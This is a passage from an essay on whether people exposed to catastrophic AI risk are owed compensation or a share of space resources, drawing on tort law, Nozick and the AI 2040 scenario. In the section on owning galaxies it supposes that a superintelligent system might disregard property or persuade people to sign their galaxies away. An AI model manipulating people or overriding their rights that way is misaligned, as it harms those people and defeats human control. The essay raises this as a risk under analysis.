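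Punitive damages are also limited by what developers can pay. A 1 per cent risk of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. At $10 million each, that is $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year, and no company or insurer could pay more than a tiny part of it. Punitive damages might therefore work for risks of one in a million, but at 1 per cent, raising them would barely deter a developer that already could not pay. The insurance requirement might work better at that level, because a developer could not release a system that no insurer would cover.

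Punitive damages usually go to whoever brings the case, so in the example the $160 billion would go to the victims of the power cut. The girl in Azerbaijan might be safer as a result, but she would receive no money. Legislators could change this too, since some American states already take a share of punitive awards for public funds. If they divided the $160 billion among everyone the system had endangered, each person would get $20. Before the release, a 50 per cent chance of $20 would be worth $10 on average, which is the price of the risk in this example. The money would also reach people who later died in a catastrophe, if the court finished the case in time.

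## Whether survivors are owed compensation or a share of the gains

A payment of $10 for a one-in-a-million risk compensates each person for the risk, but it does not depend on what the company earns by imposing it. If the system makes the company $10 trillion, everyone still gets $10. The woman whose neighbour drove her car to the casino objected to this kind of payment because she wanted part of his winnings. If survivors can make the same objection, the first premise of the already-compensated reply is false. Even if opponents proved that abundance and cures far exceed what survivors lost, they would not have answered that objection.

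### Who keeps the surplus

The philosopher Robert Nozick, best known for defending private property and a state that does little except protect it, offers unexpected support to people who want to divide up the galaxies' resources. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why people should not be free to infringe one another's rights whenever they pay full compensation afterwards. One of his answers is that this would set the price of every right at the lowest amount its owner would accept.

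Suppose a farmer would rent her field to a music festival for £1,000 but no less, and the organisers would pay up to £10,000. If they negotiate, they will settle somewhere in between and both will gain. If the organisers can move in without her agreement and pay full compensation, she gets £1,000 and they keep the £9,000 surplus. Nozick admits he has no theory of the fair price between the two figures, but he sees no reason why one side should always get all the benefit of an exchange.

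*Market compensation* is his term for the price the two sides would have negotiated beforehand, and he notes that it is usually more than full compensation. The woman whose garden appeared in the film received full compensation but not market compensation.

An AI transition could leave a similar gap. Suppose a benefit worth 1 unit would fully compensate each survivor for the exposure, and a successful transition produces gains of 100 units per person. Giving each survivor only full compensation leaves 99 for the developers. If she and the developers split that surplus equally, she gets 49.5 on top of the 1, or 50.5 in total. Abundance worth 20 to her is twenty times full compensation, but less than half of what an equal split would give her.

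There is no special reason to prefer the equal split, though. It treats each exposed person as making a separate deal with the developers, so the developers collect 49.5 units for each of the eight billion people exposed. If everyone on Earth, developers included, were an equal partner, each would get 100 units. But 20 units would be enough under any rule that gave each exposed person no more than about 19 per cent of the surplus.

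In the English case *Wrotham Park Estate v Parkside Homes* (1974), a company built houses in breach of a covenant, a binding promise attached to the land. The neighbouring estate could have enforced the covenant, but the houses had not reduced the value of its land. The judge refused to order their demolition and instead awarded the estate what it might reasonably have charged for its permission, which he put at £2,500, or 5 per cent of the company's expected profit. By that standard, a share of 20 units out of 100 would be generous.

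### A price that eight billion people must accept

Nozick thought negotiation was the best way to discover the market price. That would not work for a project that needs everyone's permission, because each of eight billion people could demand nearly all the gains in return for not blocking it. Governments that build roads have the same problem with landowners, which is one reason they can take land without agreement. Under the rule in *Bauman v. Ross*, the owner gets the value of what he has lost and no share of the road's value to everybody else.

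This is a good reason not to pay people the most they could extract. But it applies less to AI developers than to road builders, because Congress authorised the roads in *Bauman*, and no legislature has authorised a company to override the objections of the whole world.

Nozick also thought that some sellers should receive no more than their costs. In his example, an author's research turns up an embarrassing fact about someone, and including it would help sell the book. The author may charge that person for leaving it out, but only as much as the author would lose in royalties, because the buyer is paying merely for relief from harm. The girl in Azerbaijan is more like the farmer with the field than like this author, because the developers are proposing to do something to her. A developer might argue that people with a veto over AI are like the author, since they are selling only their agreement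 not to get in the way, but she is not proposing to do anything to the developers.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining the bargain instead as a kind of insurance. Nobody yet knows for certain who will build superintelligence, and most people would gain much less from a second fortune than from a first. Most people would therefore benefit from agreeing now that whoever builds it will share some of the gains. They think the same holds for power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's.

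This agreement would be easier to reach than eight billion separate ones, but it might not include any galaxies. People buy insurance against outcomes that would badly hurt them, so they would insist on a good income, medical care and some guaranteed rights, but might not pay much to insure against ending up with only one planet.

### Wages for danger and shares in the venture

People are already paid for taking risks in two ways. Hazard pay depends on the danger, not on what the work earns. The US military's imminent danger pay has for years been up to $225 a month, whatever the operation achieves, and an oil-field diver on triple pay has no claim to the oil. Investors, by contrast, get a share of whatever the venture makes, in exchange for accepting that they may get nothing.

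In 2005 the artist David Choe painted murals in Facebook's offices and chose to be paid in shares. Newspapers estimated the shares were worth about $200 million when the company went public in 2012. If he had chosen cash, he would have had no grounds to complain later, because he would have turned down the shares himself. Survivors of an AI transition would have had no such choice, so opponents of giving them a share of the gains cannot assume that they agreed to go without one.

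Hazard pay also works differently when nobody can refuse the job. Suppose ten divers would accept a dangerous job for at least $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $10 in extra pay. A company that needs three divers can hire the three most willing for $3 each. But an AI transition exposes everyone to the risk, as if the company had to send all ten. To get them all to agree to the same payment, it would have to offer $10, which would more than compensate nine of them. And some people would refuse at any price, so no payment would get everyone to agree.

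The comparison with an investor also fails because an investor's money buys the computers, while the girl contributed nothing that the developers used. If she had never been born, they could have built the same machines at the same cost.

### Whether being endangered earns anything

Opponents of giving survivors a share of the gains can point to delivery vans. A van puts every pedestrian on its route at slight risk, yet nobody thinks the pedestrians own part of the delivery company. They are entitled to careful driving, and to damages if the van hits them, but the profit belongs to the people who supplied the van and did the work.

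*Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), a Kentucky case, shows that someone who has lost nothing can still be owed a share of the gains. Edwards, a landowner, found the entrance to the Great Onyx Cave on his property and charged tourists to see the cave. About a third of it lay under the land of his neighbour Lee, who had no way into it and had lost no money. The court awarded Lee's side a proportionate share of the net profits. The tourists had paid partly to see Lee's section of the cave, but nobody who buys an AI system is paying for the girl to be in danger. People whose writing was used to train the models have a better claim to a share like Lee's, but that claim has nothing to do with the risk and would leave out a child who had never written anything.

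Defenders of the fair-share claim can answer that the developers did use something of the girl's. She had a right not to be put in danger, the developers could not proceed without infringing it, and permission to infringe it has a price. The pedestrians are different because they also drive cars and order parcels, so the risks they impose on one another roughly cancel out. The girl imposes no comparable risk on the developers.

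I think this answer works, but it justifies less than a galaxy for everyone. It makes the size of the payment depend on the right that developers infringed, and so on the danger. A company that could build superintelligence with no risk would endanger no one, so under this argument it could keep every galaxy. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think people have a claim to the galaxies for some reason other than the danger.

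The most obvious reason to share the gains from a successful AI transition is that nobody owns them. Suppose the captain of a small boat takes a shortcut through a reef without asking his passengers, and they all land safely on an uninhabited island. He has no right to claim the whole island because he steered. The passengers can demand a fair share of it, and so can a swimmer they picked up after the reef. The passengers also have a separate complaint against the captain for the fright he gave them, but a piece of the island would be the right compensation for that only by coincidence.

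### What a galaxy would add to a rich life

Even if survivors could claim more than full compensation, they would still have to show that a cosmic share was worth having, which depends on what they already had. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, everyone in *AI 2040*, the scenario whose epilogue allows for a wealthy underclass, starts to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year in 2033. By 2035 the dividend has reached $1.6 million a year, adjusted for falling prices. The average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement.

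In this scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, so people would have received the dividend for several years before the most dangerous step. Anyone who then died in a catastrophe would have had some use of the money. The dividend would work partly as an advance payment, even if nobody intended it as one.

Bostrom and colleagues expect that a small part of a very large economy could nearly satisfy many of the desires for which money has diminishing returns. Jones's formula suggests how little might then be left to gain. It sets a year's wellbeing at 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of $40,000. An average American who consumed $40,000 a year and then received the full dividend would consume 41 times as much as before, and her wellbeing would be about 6.98. Since the formula never goes above 7, a galaxy that she could use only to consume more would improve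 her life by at most 0.35 per cent, which over 1,400 years is equivalent to about five extra years.

But the formula has this ceiling built in. In another version of Jones's model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Becoming a trillion times richer would then nearly quadruple her wellbeing. Nobody has observed people that rich, so choosing between the two versions is mostly guesswork at this scale.

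Critics of the epilogue rely on a different argument, that years of life eventually increase almost in proportion to energy. This may be right in principle, but if someone could store all the energy the Sun gives out over its lifetime, and used 10 kilowatts, about as much as an average American uses now, it would last her more than 10^32 years. The smaller of the equal shares worked out at the beginning was 125 million stars.

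A survivor would probably die of something else long before she ran out of energy. At the yearly risk of death in Bostrom's simplest model, only about one person in 1,100 would live another 10,000 years. Distance also limits what she could use. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so if she had 1,400 years to live, she could own all of it and still die long before a probe she sent could reach it.

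A galaxy might help her live longer only once accidents were also no longer a serious danger. Bostrom and colleagues think this could plausibly happen soon after superintelligence arrives, perhaps because people could exist in digital form. They add that people who expected to live that long would care more about benefits very far in the future. Someone who wanted a larger or faster mind would also need much more than 10 kilowatts.

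Suppose a cosmic share made her life a thousand times longer. Bostrom uses a discount rate from health economics, which values later years less than earlier ones. At that rate, the longer life would be worth about 166 times as much as the shorter one, so she ought to accept a 99.4 per cent risk of immediate death to get it. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that the rate doesn't make sense over such long periods and that, for most people, the value of additional time eventually levels off.

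Even survivors who wanted much more energy could start with the solar system. In Forethought's example, a country or company that captured the solar system's unowned resources might have a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. Split equally among eight billion people, that would give each person an eighth of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, or more than a thousand times the energy humanity uses today. This would also be a share of cosmic resources, and a survivor could use it within her lifetime.

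Some desires have no natural limit. A person who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible would find $1.6 million a year a poor substitute for a galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the cosmic endowment could support 10^35 human lives, so an equal share could support about 10^25. She might reasonably say that abundance had given her almost nothing she cared about. But she would be nearly as pleased if somebody else owned the galaxy and filled it with happy people, so she wants a certain kind of future, and owning part of it is only one way to bring that about.

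### Tickets to the universe

*AI 2040* includes a plan for handing out galaxies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved this material to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because discussing which kind of auction to use might put off policymakers in Washington. In the epilogue, everyone receives a ticket. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes each ticket as worth about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe.

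If the reachable universe contains 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, a ten-billionth of that matter equals two Milky Ways, and an equal split among eight billion people gives each person 2.5. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens by advising readers not to settle for less than three galaxies. These figures are much higher than the earlier star counts suggest, partly because most ordinary matter is thin gas rather than stars.

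Under the plan, people could sell their tickets, perhaps after a waiting period, and the rich would end up with many more galaxies than everyone else. Buyers' total wealth sets a rough ceiling on the price. The world's assets were worth about $500 trillion in early 2026. If all the galaxies together were worth that much, each would cost $25,000. After a 200-fold rise in wealth, the price would be $5 million, and someone who sold 2.5 galaxies would receive $12.5 million, about eight years of the dividend at its 2035 level.

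That is a lot of money for something she may never have wanted, but it would not transform the life of someone who already received $1.6 million a year. The reader in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that most people would sell at all. Even those who cared little about space might care slightly, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of them. A low market price would then reflect how little money buyers had compared with what they wanted to buy, rather than the value of a galaxy.

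Critics would rather ban the sale of galaxies. They point to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry. A ban would prevent this, but it would be a strange condition to attach to compensation. A driver who dents someone's car should not pay her in furniture that she is forbidden to sell. The ban makes sense only if the ticket is meant to give people lasting control over part of the future rather than to repay them for a past risk.

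The timing of the tickets raises a similar problem. The supplement considers giving out 10 per cent of space resources at first, another 10 per cent a century later, and another 10 per cent after a thousand years. There is a good case for going slowly. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed on how to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage, when nobody had a map and Columbus thought he had reached Asia. The people already living there had no part in the agreement. Later rounds would let people correct mistakes like these and include those who were not yet born. But survivors who are owed compensation should not have to wait a thousand years for most of it.

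The plan also sets aside 10 per cent for people who behaved altruistically. Critics expect people to learn to fake altruism, or to ignore the reward and take what they can before the transition. Unlike the risk-bearing claim, this part would reward people for their own conduct rather than for risks others imposed on them.

### Whether anyone can own a galaxy

A claim to a share of the gains is worth nothing if nobody honours it. *On owning galaxies* argues that property always depends on force. The Aztecs owned a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it because they were stronger. A superintelligent system would be stronger than any human owner, and even if it respected contracts, it could probably persuade people to sign their galaxies away. A system that really cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when someone switched it on.

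Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies in the comments that developers may succeed in building systems that simply follow their instructions, including instructions to obey the law. Governments and companies would then keep much of their old structure, partly because nobody would have time to replace it, and money could hold its value. He presents this as only one of several possibilities. The question of compensating survivors arises in roughly this scenario, because without some working institutions nobody could pay compensation or refuse it.

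Owners would still need protection from each other. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains that this is difficult because news travels no faster than light. If someone conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and prepare a response. The space governance supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent guard to stop the settlers from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought develops the idea but would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It also warns that if all the guards were identical, one flaw could affect every colony at once.

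These doubts also apply to the abundance, since a machine that can ignore a title to Andromeda can also ignore a law that gives everyone $1.6 million a year. But a survivor can spend each year's income as it arrives and will know at once if the payments stop, whereas she might not learn for two million years that her galaxy had been stolen. A careful person would therefore trade a very large claim in space for quite a small secure income, and anyone who offers such claims as payment should not value them as if the survivor already controlled the galaxies.

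### When a share completes a payment

Suppose survivors are entitled to market compensation, and the right price is 50.5 units. If the abundance worth 20 units comes out of the venture's gains, it counts towards that price, just as a first instalment of £1,000 would count towards the rent of the field. Survivors are then owed another 30.5 units, which a cosmic share of that value would cover. A share worth 50.5 would pay them the first 20 twice. If survivors are instead entitled only to full compensation, they have already received it many times over, and any cosmic share given for the same exposure repeats the payment.

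The figure of 100 units per person is also uncertain, because it depends on what galaxies are worth. If people's wants are soon satisfied, galaxies add little to anyone's life, including the developers' own. The gains might then be only 21 units per person, and an equal split of the surplus would give each survivor 11, less than the 20 she has. If people can keep turning energy into valuable life almost without limit, the gains might be a million units per person, and 20 would be a tiny part of them. Developers therefore can't consistently tell survivors that a galaxy would do them no good and insist on keeping the galaxies because they are so valuable.

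They could do so consistently only if they wanted something unusual. A developer might long to fill a thousand galaxies with copies of himself, while the girl in Azerbaijan wants an orchard, her family and a long life. The galaxies are worth almost nothing to her and a great deal to him, just as the field was worth £1,000 to the farmer and £10,000 to the festival. Full compensation would give her the orchard. If she also held a share of the galaxies, he would have to offer her something for it, and since she would have no use for more money, she might ask for a say in how he treats the copies.
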